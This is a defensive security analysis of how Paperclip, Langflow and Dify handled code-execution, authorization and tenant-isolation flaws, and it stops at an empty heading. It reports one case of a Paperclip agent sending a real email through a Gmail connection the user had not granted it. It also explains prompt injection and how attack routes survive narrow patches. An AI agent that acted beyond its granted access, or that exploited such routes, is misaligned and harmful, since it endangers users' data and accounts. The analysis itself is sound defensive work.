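# Patching or redesign after AI platform vulnerabilities: does closing a reported route prevent the next one?

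## What a patch closes and what a design change alters

An AI platform is software for building, running or connecting AI applications. Some platforms are workflow builders, where a user links a language model to documents and other programs on a visual canvas. Others are frameworks for agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions), gateways that forward requests to the companies selling models, or clouds that host models for many customers at once.

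A platform of this kind combines things that a cautious administrator would keep apart. It needs a paid key to call a commercial model and access to a customer's contracts to answer questions about them. An agent that repairs software has to run code, and a default installation often runs it on the platform's own server. Eli Ainhorn, a researcher at the security company Noma Labs, told SC Media that such tools concentrate command-line access, stored memory, keys and private code behind weak or missing boundaries. A flaw that allows remote code execution, meaning an outsider can run their own code on the server, therefore tends to have a large blast radius (everything the attacker can reach afterwards).

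Developers usually respond to a reported flaw by releasing a new version that closes the reported route. People who study these products disagree about whether this prevents an equivalent attack by another route. The best-known reason for doubt is Langflow, a workflow builder that had repeated code-execution flaws in 2025 and 2026. The alternative is to change how the software works, which is slower and can remove features users like.

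### Routes, sinks and rules

Suppose an application lets a user reach a stored document by opening its page, downloading it, or previewing it in the search results. Each of these is a route, a sequence of code that leads from an input an attacker controls to a dangerous operation, called the sink. Here the input is the document's number and the sink is reading the file. The security rule, or invariant, is that only the owner may read the document, and it must hold on every route to the sink.

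Someone reports that the download link works for any logged-in user. A patch is a code change, shipped in a new version, that fixes that particular problem. If the developers only add an ownership check to the download code, the search preview may still lack one. An unguarded preview would be a variant, which has the same cause as a known flaw but appears in another product or gives an attacker another route. An incomplete fix leaves the original flaw exploitable, for instance because the new check misses one form of the download request.

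A root-cause fix is a patch that restores the rule on all existing routes to the sink. A design change removes the sink, enforces the rule in one place that no route can avoid, or limits what a successful attack can reach. In the document example, a single function could fetch every file and refuse requests from strangers. Unlike a root-cause fix, a design change should also keep the rule in force on routes that developers add later.

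Much of the evidence about flaws comes from public lists, which have limitations. A CVE is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability, so a count of CVEs is not a count of causes. The count can also miss severe flaws. Two flaws with severity scores of 9.8 and 10 out of 10 had no CVE when CERT-Renater, the security team of the French research network, circulated advisories about them in its *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN400* (2026).

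The KEV catalogue is narrower, listing only vulnerabilities known to be exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA created it through *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies, and adds a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that attackers are actively using it. A flaw's absence from KEV is therefore weak evidence that nobody has quietly exploited it.

### Paperclip: one sink, several routes

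Paperclip is an open-source program for running teams of AI agents, which it groups into "companies". Each company is a tenant, one of several customers sharing the same service. In *Breaking the Paperclip*, an August 2026 analysis of the program's flaws, Sagi Layani of Oasis Security explained that an agent's configuration can name a command, which a component called the process adapter launches on the server. This is an intended feature, but it lets anyone who can add and start an agent of this type run code with the server's own privileges, so the security of the whole installation depends on who may add one.

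Creating a company directly required an instance administrator, the highest role. A user could also create a company by importing a bundle of files, agents included, which required only a lower role called "board". Paperclip let strangers register by default without verifying an email address, and a new user could approve their own request for a lasting board credential. An outsider could therefore go from having no account to running commands on the server. The flaw became CVE-2026-41679 and scored 10.0. Layani attributed it to a mismatch between two operations that do the same thing, because the import code treated a company as data to move when it was also installing something executable.

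The developers wrote a good patch. They applied a shared check to both the preview and the execution of an import, so only an instance administrator can now import a new company, and importing into an existing one requires access to it. They also added regression tests that fail if a later change removes the check, but they left open registration in place.

Stricter import rules did not fix a second flaw that Layani reported, in the mode Paperclip uses by default on a developer's own computer. In that mode, the server treated every request from the same machine as coming from an administrator, so those requests passed any check for administrator rights. A malicious web page could use a technique called DNS rebinding to relay requests through the victim's browser to the local server and reach the same command-running sink. The developers closed this route by adding a check that rejects requests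 with unfamiliar hostnames before the server assigns any identity.

Other people found more ways to run commands on the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-41208 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records one that anyone with an agent's key could use. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Paperclipai/Server package* (2026), a list kept by the code-hosting company GitLab, attributes it to agents' ability to edit their own configuration, including a command that the server runs when it prepares a workspace. The same list includes a similar flaw in the command that cleans up a workspace. That makes at least four routes to running commands on the host. The workspace commands go through different code from the process adapter, so whether all four share a sink depends on how narrowly one defines the sink, but the distinction makes no difference to an attacker.

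The clearest variant concerned other customers' data. Paperclip's code let any board user, even one who had just signed up and belonged to no company, create an access token for an agent in any company on the server. GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026) describes this as the same class of mistake in different code, which the import patch had not covered. The reporter confirmed it on a build that already had the import fix. According to the text CERT-Renater circulated, an AI-assisted scanner called pwnkit found the flaw while searching for variants of the import flaw, and a correct version of the missing check was twelve lines below the faulty code. The reporter wrote that the import fix "did not audit sibling routes" and asked for a sweep of the whole codebase.

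The reporter had predicted something like this in the original advisory of 10 April. The copy at Wiz's *GHSA-68qg-g8mg-6pr7* lists what a self-made board user could still do after a fix to import, such as approving or rejecting other companies' pending requests and cancelling their agents' runs. The last item is "Wait for the next authorization bug to appear." The reporter considered the root cause to be that strangers could become board users at all. The token advisory blamed code that accepted the board role where it should have checked company membership, and Layani's analysis blamed the mismatch between creating and importing. Each diagnosis is defensible and leads to a different fix, so the advice to "fix the root cause" is less definite than it sounds.

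Paperclip's *v2026.325.0* (2026), released on 25 March, introduced full company import with a new interface and the browser sign-in that issued board credentials. Sixteen days later, an advisory described an attack that combined these two new features.

Paperclip is a single young project, so its record is limited evidence. Researchers looked harder at it after the first advisory, which inflates the cluster of April findings. Ordinary users received the fixes for import, the token flaw and both workspace commands in a single upgrade, version 2026.416.0. The Hacker News' *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Attackers Run Host Commands via Malicious Agent Imports* (2026) found no authoritative report of real attacks as of 5 August 2026, and CVE-2026-41679 was not in KEV on that date, although the security company Rapid7 had published a tool in June that automates the attack. The case shows that equivalent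 routes existed when the developers closed one of them, but not how often attackers find such routes.

### Four properties of a safer design

Per-object authorization means checking, for each record a user requests, that this user may access it. The token flaw lacked this check. The server checked whether the caller was a board user but never looked up which company owned the agent. A per-object check would have blocked the request and prevented the attack outright. Such checks work only where somebody has written them, and Layani traced other exposed routes to that weakness. The server let requests with no identity continue, and each route had to reject them itself. Layani's remedy is to deny by default and keep a short explicit list of public routes. Paperclip moved some way in this direction with *v2026.525.0* (2026), which put changes to the assignment of tasks and agents behind a common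 authorization service.

State isolation keeps each tenant's or session's data, memory and credentials out of reach of the others. It can prevent harm even when there is no attacker. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Paperclipai package* (2026) includes a user's report that a Paperclip agent sent a real email through a Gmail connection the user had set up in ChatGPT but never in Paperclip, which isolation would have prevented. Isolation also limits the damage after a break-in. Since Paperclip's *v2026.618.0* (2026), each company has had its own keys for signing login tokens, so someone who steals one company's key cannot use it to forge access to another.

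Telemetry redaction removes secrets and private content from logs and traces (records of what the software did, step by step) before the platform stores or sends them. Logs reach people and outside services that should not have passwords. Redaction mostly limits damage, because someone who reads a leaked log learns what happened but gets no credential to use next. It does little against someone already running code on the server, who can look for the secrets directly. Redaction can also proceed route by route, as patching does. Paperclip's *v2026.416.0* (2026) removed bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, from the server logs in April. The June release removed passwords and tokens from error lines, and Paperclip's *v2026.722.0* (2026) removed cookies in July. A logger that wrote only approved fields would not need a separate rule for each kind of secret.

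A sandbox is an environment that limits the files, network and credentials that code inside it can reach. GitLab's *GHSA-w8hx-hqjv-vjcq* (2026) describes a Paperclip flaw that let any agent run commands on the server and read its model keys, signing secrets and database credentials. In a sandbox without those secrets, the same commands would have run but could not have exposed them. For agents, limiting damage in this way may matter more than access checks, because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. An agent misled this way acts with permissions it legitimately holds, so an access check would not stop it. Sandboxes also need care over which files are copied into them. Paperclip introduced pluggable sandboxes as a beta feature in April, and in July its developers stopped copying one coding agent's whole settings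 directory into the sandbox and began copying only listed files.

### Three positions and what they predict

The position closest to official practice is to patch and upgrade first. CISA's (2026) directive BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June, ranks flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, a flaw that meets all four conditions must be fixed within three days. On an exposed server, Paperclip's import flaw met every condition except known exploitation.

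The best argument for this position is that organisations often leave known vulnerabilities unfixed. CISA officials, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, wrote that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, with a median time of 43 days. A better design in the next version protects only those who install it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, is among those who doubt even the three-day rule. These figures cover all kinds of software and only flaws already discovered, so they measure the backlog and not variants. The directive also applies to agencies that operate software, and an operator can seldom redesign a product.

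If patching first is the right approach, the next successful attack on an AI platform should come through a published route on a server whose owner had not upgraded. New flaws in a patched product should have varied causes and should not cluster around the sink the developers just defended. Repeated break-ins on fully upgraded servers would be strong evidence against this approach.

Those who would fix the root cause and search for variants agree that patching is urgent but think the patch is too small. The token advisory makes this argument, and pwnkit shows that the search is becoming easier for attackers as well as defenders. Paperclip's developers took a version of this approach in *v2026.427.0* (2026), which tightened authorization across many more API routes and added tests for them eleven days after the April fixes. On this view, the next flaw should appear soon after the first disclosure,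 in code that already existed and lacks the same check. A thorough sweep should then make flaws of that class rare without any redesign. If the same mistake keeps appearing in code written after the sweep, that would be evidence against this view.

The case for changing the design begins with that worry. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media that the authorization checks in front of Paperclip's process adapter were the only thing preventing an outsider from running code on the server. If one is missing, no later defense stops the attacker.

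A similar question arises in a dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the security company OX Security found that software built on the standard's official code would run whatever command a user's configuration supplied, and called this an architectural failure rather than a coding mistake. Anthropic did not consider it a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file, and it holds developers responsible for securing the code. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to discover and contain the same hazard. Much depends on whether the person who approves the configuration is also the person whose machine runs it. On a shared server they may well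 be different people, as Paperclip's import flaw showed.

If advocates of redesign are right, new features will keep bringing new variants as long as each route needs its own check. After a real design change, flaws of the affected class should become much rarer, even in new code, and successful attacks should give attackers access to less. The remaining problems should occur at the new boundary, as sandbox escapes or mistakes in the central check. The case for redesign would be weak if variants kept appearing at the old rate, or if sandboxes failed about as often as the checks they were meant to back up.

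The most useful fact about any later flaw is therefore when the code containing it was written. A variant in old code suggests that the earlier search was incomplete, while one in a new feature suggests that the design lets developers repeat the mistake. Counts of flaws alone are misleading, because each disclosure draws more people to look for them. The Paperclip case slightly favours redesign, because the import route was a recent feature and its older equivalent had the right check. Paperclip's rules also have to keep up with changes to the product. The August release made import and export the only supported way to move a company between installations, and deliberately widened what agents may write to by default (Paperclip, 2026).

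## Langflow: repeated code-execution flaws in 2025 and 2026

Langflow is an open-source workflow builder backed by DataStax and IBM, and IBM now handles reports of its vulnerabilities. Users assemble an AI agent from components on a canvas, and they can edit and run the Python code behind each component. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes this as remote code execution offered as a feature to anyone with an account, and notes that Langflow by design has no sandbox for that code. Sunkavally works for Horizon3.ai, the security company that reported the first flaw in the series.

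Langflow's purpose is to run users' code, so its developers cannot simply remove the step that executes it, which in most of these cases is a call to Python's built-in exec function. They have to ensure that only people with an account can get code to that step. Safety depends on whether every route checks for an account, and on whom Langflow treats as having one.

### A login check in front of running code

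One Langflow endpoint (a server address that accepts requests from other programs) checks a user's code for mistakes before the code goes into a workflow. To do this, Langflow executed the code's function definitions. Python evaluates some expressions as soon as it defines a function, so the check could run any code the sender had put in those expressions. The endpoint required no login, even on servers whose owners had turned logins on. Sunkavally noticed the problem within minutes of opening the source code. The faulty code had been in Langflow since its earliest versions, about two years before.

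Horizon3.ai reported the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, on 22 February 2025, and the developers released a fix in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. Another researcher published a working exploit on 9 April. Decoy servers at the SANS Technology Institute recorded scans for the endpoint two days later, according to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025), and CISA had added the flaw to KEV by 6 May. Cashdollar's *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (2026) reports that attackers were still using it in July 2026, more than fifteen months after the fix. That supports the argument that organisations should upgrade before they worry about variants, although later flaws involve the same endpoint and some of the attack traffic may have reached servers running 1.3.0 or newer.

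The 2025 fix added a login check, though some accounts say it stopped Langflow from executing the code. In a later advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the maintainers wrote that they had fixed the endpoint "by adding authentication". Sunkavally gave the same description in April 2025. Langflow stopped executing the code only in version 1.10.1, which IBM was recommending by July 2026. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* reports that Langflow now compiles each function definition to find errors but never runs it, and that a new test fails if anyone reverses this change.

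Sunkavally pointed out that the login check still let an ordinary user become a superuser, with full control. Ordinary users could already do that by running code in a component, so the patch was adequate by Langflow's own rules, provided that the login kept unauthorized people out.

The login check probably had no effect on a default installation. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects vulnerability reports and passes them to software makers, sent Langflow's developers two reports about the same endpoint on 18 July 2025. It asked for news in September and for a fix in October, then published both reports on 9 January 2026 with the flaws still unfixed. Zero Day Initiative (2026) described CVE-2026-0768 as a failure to validate submitted code before executing it. The other flaw, CVE-2026-0770, concerned the environment in which Langflow executes that code, and Zero Day Initiative's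 *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026) stated that an attacker needs no login. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770* (2026) lists version 1.4.2, released after the login check was added, as affected.

The most likely explanation is a default setting called automatic login. According to a July 2025 security notice from Langflow, servers older than version 1.5 with this setting on logged every visitor in as a superuser and required no key for requests, so everyone passed the check in the code. Vaghela disagrees in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*, writing that CVE-2026-0770 can be exploited whether automatic login is on or off. That claim conflicts with the maintainers' account of the 2025 fix and fits poorly with Vaghela's own conclusion that turning automatic login off prevents mass exploitation.

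Attackers were using CVE-2026-0770 by 27 June 2026. According to Resecurity, researchers recorded more than 220 attempts from 64 addresses before CISA added the flaw to KEV on 21 July. Indusface's *CVE-2026-0768* describes a sharp rise in attempts against the other flaw in late August, and *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on it on 1 September.

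### Public flows, where a login check would break the product

A Langflow user can mark a workflow, or "flow", as public and share a link to it. Aviral Srivastava, who found the next flaw, wrote on HackerNoon that most production Langflow chatbots work this way, so the endpoint that runs public flows has to accept people without an account. Srivastava compared its code with that of the equivalent endpoint for logged-in users and found that both accepted an optional flow definition from the caller. If a caller sent one to the public endpoint, Langflow ran it, including any Python code it contained, instead of the flow stored in its database. Srivastava reported the flaw, CVE-2026-33017, on 26 February 2026.

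The developers could not reuse the 2025 fix, a login requirement, because it would have blocked every public chatbot along with the attack, as Srivastava told The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). The endpoint had to stay open to anonymous callers, so the fix had to restrict them to running only the owner's stored flow. Srivastava proposed removing the optional flow definition from the public endpoint, and the developers did so. Xakep.ru's *Агент ноль-ноль-дырка. Разбираем CVE в популярном ИИ-инструменте Langflow* (2026), which examined the change in the source code, noted that substituting a definition had been convenient for debugging.

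This is a better kind of fix than the 2025 one. It removes the attacker's input, so there is no filter to get wrong and no setting that can switch off the protection. But it covers only this endpoint.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw within 20 hours of the advisory's publication on 17 March 2026. No exploit code was public, and the attackers worked from the advisory's description. They took keys and credentials that gave access to connected databases. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 25 March.

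Upgrading promptly would not have helped at that point, because no official release contained the fix. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan of the software company JFrog report in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (2026) that they looked through the changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the patch. The public exploit then worked against both the Python package and the official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software), but failed against a nightly build of the upcoming version 1.9.0. The maintainers confirmed that the fix was in 1.9.0 and quickly corrected the list of affected versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) now includes 1.8.2 in that list.

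JFrog's finding therefore concerns a missing patch, not a weak one, so it is not evidence that closing a route leaves a variant open. It does show how an organisation could have followed the official advice on 25 March, recorded the flaw as fixed and still been exposed.

A later record raises more doubt about the fix in 1.9.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), published in June, describes code execution by strangers through shared flows in versions before 1.9.2. The maintainers' advisory, which Corgea's *Langflow* reproduces, describes the same endpoint and weakness as the original flaw: a caller can supply Python code inside the flow definition. Either the 1.9.0 fix was incomplete, or a second researcher reported the original flaw and the maintainers attached a later version number.

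Langflow also made the 2025 mistake in a second validator. Its Agentic Assistant, which uses a model to write component code, ran that code on the server while checking it (CVE-2026-33873). Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version. The advisory, preserved in GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC*, recommended removing all execution from validation. That advice also applied to the older validator, which kept executing code until version 1.10.1.

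### Files and ownership

Attackers can also get code onto a server by writing a file to the right place. Pentest-Tools' *Langflow - Arbitrary File Write & Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists one such flaw, CVE-2026-33309, which dates from 24 March 2026. According to its CVE description, it bypasses the patch for CVE-2025-68478, an earlier flaw in how Langflow handled file names. That patch checked names on some incoming requests, but an upload could carry its name in a part of the request that the check did not cover, and the storage code still did not confine files to its own folder. CVE-2026-5027 involves the same kind of upload and may well be the same flaw.

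CVE-2026-55255 is a different kind of flaw. One endpoint didn't check who owned a flow, so a logged-in user could run another user's flow by supplying its identifier. Flows often contain keys and passwords, which running the flow can expose. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), Sysdig saw attackers exploit the flaw on 25 June 2026, and CISA added it to KEV on 7 July. One attacker used it alongside CVE-2026-33017 on the same server and put far more effort into CVE-2026-33017.

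According to Sysdig's explanation of that preference, the ownership flaw offers nothing that running code does not on a server with one owner. On a hosted service that puts each customer's code in a separate sandbox, code execution alone does not get an attacker out of the sandbox, but the ownership flaw makes the platform itself run the victim's flow with the victim's credentials. Per-object authorization therefore matters more than isolation there.

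Langflow's developers had already fixed a similar problem in a shared function. According to the advisory for CVE-2026-34046, which GitLab reproduces, reading, changing and deleting a flow all go through that function, so correcting one line there covered "the full attack surface". The fix did not protect the endpoint in CVE-2026-55255, which runs flows and had no ownership check, because a central check protects only the routes that use it.

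### Automatic login

Automatic login suits a developer working alone on one computer. The setting's description in the source code warns against using it anywhere else, yet it stayed on by default for years. The developers tightened it in stages. Version 1.5 required a key for requests, but a second setting, also on by default, waived the requirement. The developers planned to remove that waiver in 1.6. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication* documentation for version 1.9, requests need authentication even with automatic login on.

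By then the remaining problem was that anyone could obtain the credentials. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), dated 2 July, describes CVE-2026-9103, in which a default server gave any caller a superuser token valid for 365 days. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), also dated 2 July, describes CVE-2026-9198, which combines that token with the code validator from 2025. Both affect versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Every release since the 2025 fix had therefore kept the validator's dangerous behaviour and protected it only with a login that anyone could get on request. CISA added CVE-2026-9198 to KEV in August.

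Version 1.10.1 closed the route through the validator but still allowed anonymous logins. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens, but the server still issued them to callers with no account (Trent, 2026, *MCP as the New Attack Surface*). IBM published this flaw as CVE-2026-93680 on 28 October 2026 and described it as an incomplete fix of the control, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). An attacker who got in this way could then use a companion flaw, CVE-2026-110186, to run code through Langflow's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

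MCP gave Langflow another place where user input could lead to code execution, because the settings for a local MCP server name a command that the platform runs. Pentest-Tools' *Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0* (2026) lists CVE-2026-105740, published on 5 October, which let a logged-in user run commands through these settings. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* includes an earlier flaw in the same area that let an attacker create MCP server settings despite a restriction to requests from the same machine. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) attributes another earlier flaw to a blocklist of dangerous environment variables that omitted three, and a blocklist stops only the cases its developers thought of.

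### Classifying the flaws

In this table, "failed fix" means an earlier patch left the flaw exploitable, at least in a default installation. "New route" means the attacker gets user-written Python to run by a different path.

| CVE | Endpoint or component | Missing check or boundary | Fix | Fixed version | Known exploitation | Relation to earlier flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-3248 | Code validator | Login; validation without execution | Login check | 1.3.0 | April 2025; KEV by 6 May 2025 | Start of the series |
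| 2026-0768, 2026-0770 | Code validator | Effective login; validation without execution | Compile only | 1.10.1 | 0770 from 27 June 2026, KEV 21 July; 0768 by 1 September | Failed fix |
| 2026-33017 | Public flow endpoint | Limit to the owner's stored flow | No definition from the caller | 1.9.0 (1.8.2 wrongly listed) | Within 20 hours of disclosure; KEV 25 March 2026 | New route |
| 2026-33309, 2026-5027 | File storage | Limit on where uploads go | Stricter file handling | 1.9.0 for 33309 | 33309 not in KEV | Failed fix of 2025-68478; unrelated to the validator |
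| 2026-55255 | Endpoint that runs a flow by identifier | Ownership of the flow | Ownership check | 1.9.1 or 1.9.2 | 25 June 2026; KEV 7 July | Unrelated to code execution |
| 2026-9198 | Automatic login and code validator | Real login; validation without execution | Compile only; shorter-lived tokens | 1.10.1 | KEV August 2026 | Failed fix |
| 2026-105740 | MCP server settings | Limit on commands | Change to MCP settings | After 1.9.0 | Not in KEV | Unrelated; different sink |
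| 2026-93680, 2026-110186 | Automatic login and MCP | Real login | Automatic login off by default | 1.13.0 | None confirmed by early November 2026 | Failed fix (93680); new route (110186) |

Sources give two fixed versions for CVE-2026-55255. Help Net Security has 1.9.2, and Pentest-Tools' *Langflow &lt; 1.9.1* (2026) has 1.9.1.

Srivastava traced CVE-2026-33017 to the same exec call as the 2025 flaw, but the table does not support a single root cause for every flaw listed. Running user-written Python inside the server process explains the validator flaws, the public-flow flaw and the MCP flaw of late October. It does not explain the missing ownership check or the MCP settings, and in the file flaws it is at most the last step.

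Anonymous superusers explain a different group of flaws that partly overlaps with these, including CVE-2026-9198, CVE-2026-93680 and probably the two Zero Day Initiative reports. They do not explain CVE-2025-3248, which could be exploited on servers with logins turned on, or CVE-2026-33017, whose endpoint needs no login by design.

Even Srivastava's narrower version needs a qualification, because CVE-2026-33017, the public-flow flaw, would still have existed if Langflow had stopped the validator from executing code in March 2025. Resecurity traces that flaw through a different function from the validator's. The change in 1.10.1 did not alter the functions that run components, because running components is legitimate.

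However, the same change would have prevented CVE-2026-0768, CVE-2026-0770 and CVE-2026-9198, all of which attackers later exploited. The change was small and removed no feature, and the developers eventually made it. This is the best evidence in Langflow's record that fixing a route with a check works out worse in the long run than removing the dangerous step. It is less clear whether anyone could have seen this at the time, since Sunkavally, who knew the code well, considered the login check sufficient under Langflow's rules.

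### What followed the changes to defaults

Langflow's developers have restricted user code but have not sandboxed all of it. One component limits which Python modules a user's code may import. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes how code could bypass this limit because Python's built-in functions remained available, and how automatic login let people exploit the flaw without credentials. Administrators can also disable custom components altogether. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that a flaw IBM disclosed on 24 August let logged-in users bypass that setting.

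The same bulletin included CVE-2026-19286, a code injection flaw in public endpoints that agents use to call one another. It applies when an owner has published an agent without a login requirement, so it closely resembles the public-flow flaw, though it came five months later and in another feature. Advocates of redesign would predict this kind of recurrence. It would be stronger evidence for their view if the feature turned out to be newer than the March fix.

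The validator may also remain a source of vulnerabilities. Version 1.10.1 left the validator's check on imported modules unchanged. Pentest-Tools' *Langflow OSS &lt;=1.12.2* (2026) lists CVE-2026-93674, published on 7 October, as unauthenticated code execution through imports. The wording suggests that the flaw is in the same function but does not confirm it.

Langflow changed its default login slowly. Its *Release notes* record that version 1.10 removed the standard superuser name and password. According to Vaghela, the official Docker images stopped logging users in automatically with the 1.11 releases. Automatic login was still on in the source code of 1.12.8, so people who installed Langflow in other ways may have kept it. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, was the first to turn it off by default generally. Owners who relied on it have to prepare an account for password sign-in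 before upgrading or risk locking themselves out. IBM offered no workaround for anyone who could not upgrade yet, and version 1.12.8, released the same day, still had the flaws.

Six weeks is too short to judge that change. Neither of the critical October flaws was in KEV on 30 October, though six other Langflow flaws were. A useful test over the coming year will be whether people without an account can still run code on a server with the new default. Flaws that require an account will probably keep appearing, because the code still runs without a sandbox.

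It is hard to say from Langflow alone how far any of this applies to other platforms. Langflow is popular, with about 151,000 stars on GitHub, and researchers search popular software harder for flaws. The number of recorded flaws also depends on how organisations report them. On 29 October IBM published CVE records for 29 other Langflow flaws at once, which reflects IBM's record-keeping more than how quickly the code was deteriorating. The Zero Day Initiative submitted two reports on one endpoint on the same day, which another organisation might have combined into one.

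There is no version of Langflow for comparison whose developers stopped executing code in 2025, turned off automatic login and built a sandbox. The repeated flaws could therefore come from bad design, from unusually thorough searching, or from a fast-growing product whose developers add endpoints faster than they can review them.

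## Dify and LiteLLM: access checks, shared data and secrets in logs

Langflow's worst flaws let strangers run code on a server. Dify is another open-source workflow builder, and the most serious flaws that researchers disclosed in it in June 2026 let one customer read another's conversations and documents. LiteLLM is a gateway that calls OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers with an organisation's stored keys. Several of its flaws let ordinary users run code or steal those keys. In October 2026, attackers also used LiteLLM's release system to steal credentials from people who installed it.

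### Four missing checks in Dify

Dify's makers run a hosted service where many organisations share one installation and anyone can open a free account. Organisations can also run Dify on their own servers. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) describes four flaws, three of which crossed the boundary between tenants on the hosted service. Both researchers work for Zafran Security, which sells vulnerability management tools. They found tens of thousands of Dify servers reachable from the internet.

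The tracing flaw, CVE-2026-41947, is the clearest case of a missing per-object check. Developers use tracing to follow costs and errors by sending a record of each exchange with the model, including the messages and replies, to an outside monitoring service. Dify's code did not check whether the person saving an application's tracing settings belonged to the tenant that owned the application. An attacker with a free account could therefore make another customer's public chatbot send every later message and reply to the attacker's own monitoring account. OSV's *Dify &lt; 1.14.2 Authorization Bypass via Trace Configuration Endpoints* (2026) attributes the flaw to this missing check.

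A similar gap, CVE-2026-41949, affected the document preview, which shows users the opening text of documents they are preparing for a chatbot. The server checked that the requested file was a document but not whose it was. According to OSV's *Dify &lt; 1.14.2 Authorization Bypass via File Preview Endpoint* (2026), any logged-in user could read up to 3,000 characters of any tenant's file by supplying its identifier. An attacker has to obtain that identifier first, for instance from a victim's browser history or through another flaw.

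CVE-2026-41950 was a narrower problem with attached files. When someone attached a file to a chat message, Dify checked that the file belonged to the sender's tenant but not that it belonged to the sender, so a chatbot could reveal one user's file to another. The flaw did not cross tenants, but it could still expose files to outsiders. Shani and Zaban found that anyone with access to a tenant's application could exploit it, and many such applications are public.

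Dify protected its files with signed links that expired after five minutes, and only someone who could see a conversation could get a link to a file in it. But the preview and attachment code accepted a file identifier without requiring a signed link. The protection applied to the links rather than the files, so any code that reached a file another way bypassed it.

The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-41948, concerned the plugin daemon, an internal service that runs add-ons. Dify's main server puts the tenant's identifier in the address of each request to this service, which relies on the address to keep tenants apart. The main server also copied user-supplied text into the address without checking it, so a caller could steer a request to another tenant's area or to an internal function. NVD's *CVE-2026-41948 Detail* describes the attackers as authenticated users, but Shani and Zaban found that one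 of the two routes did not require a login, so on a privately run server, access to the network would have been enough.

This flaw had the highest severity score of the four, 9.4 out of 10, although Shani and Zaban could reach little through it beyond performance data. They called it a fundamental architectural flaw because any function developers later add to the plugin service might be reachable the same way. The score makes more sense if it reflects the risk in future versions more than what an attacker could take in June.

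### What Dify 1.14.2 changed

Zafran sent its first report on 14 December 2025, and Dify released version 1.14.2 on 19 May 2026. The release notes, *What's New in v1.14.2?*, list the tracing fix and the preview fix as separate code changes by the same contributor, each adding a tenant check to endpoints that lacked one. The notes list no shared check for all application and file requests, so these were individual repairs. The release also added a separate check that lets only workspace administrators and owners change the default credentials of built-in tools. Dify seems to have fixed the attachment flaw earlier, since OSV's *CVE-2026-41950* lists only versions before 1.14.0 as affected.

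Sources disagree about whether version 1.14.2 fixed the plugin flaw. Shani and Zaban wrote that it patched all four flaws, and NVD's range of affected versions ends at 1.14.1. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 1.14.2 fixed every flaw except this one, which would be fixed in the next release. Other evidence supports The Hacker News. The release notes list two code changes but omit the proposed change cited in MITRE's *CVE-2026-41948*, whose number falls between them. Zafran's own timeline also ends with another patched version, 1.14.3, in June. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* advised users to add firewall rules for this flaw as well as upgrading. An organisation that relied on NVD's range could have recorded the flaw as closed while it was still open, as happened with Langflow 1.8.2.

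Patches were enough to close the reported routes for the tracing, preview and attachment flaws. A central check, or a database rule that returns only the current tenant's records, would have prevented the tracing and preview flaws. Neither would have prevented the attachment flaw if it checked only the tenant, because the attacker and victim belonged to the same one. The plugin flaw needs a different change, in which the plugin service confirms for itself which tenant a request comes from, so that a manipulated address would not work.

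The test of when developers wrote the faulty code is hard to apply here. OSV marks every Dify release since 0.2.1 as affected by the tracing flaw, but the record has no real starting point, so this probably reflects missing information rather than a bug that old. Dify also had access problems before these. GitHub's advisory database lists a permissions flaw in version 1.9.1, published in December 2025, that an attacker could exploit without an account.

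Patching also depends on the people running Dify knowing they need the patch. Shani and Zaban found that security scanners often fail to recognise Dify inside a container image, because the build process copies in plain Python code that the scanners do not link to Dify. Zafran sells a remedy for this, so its account of how common the problem is deserves some caution.

### A PDF reader left outdated for 18 months

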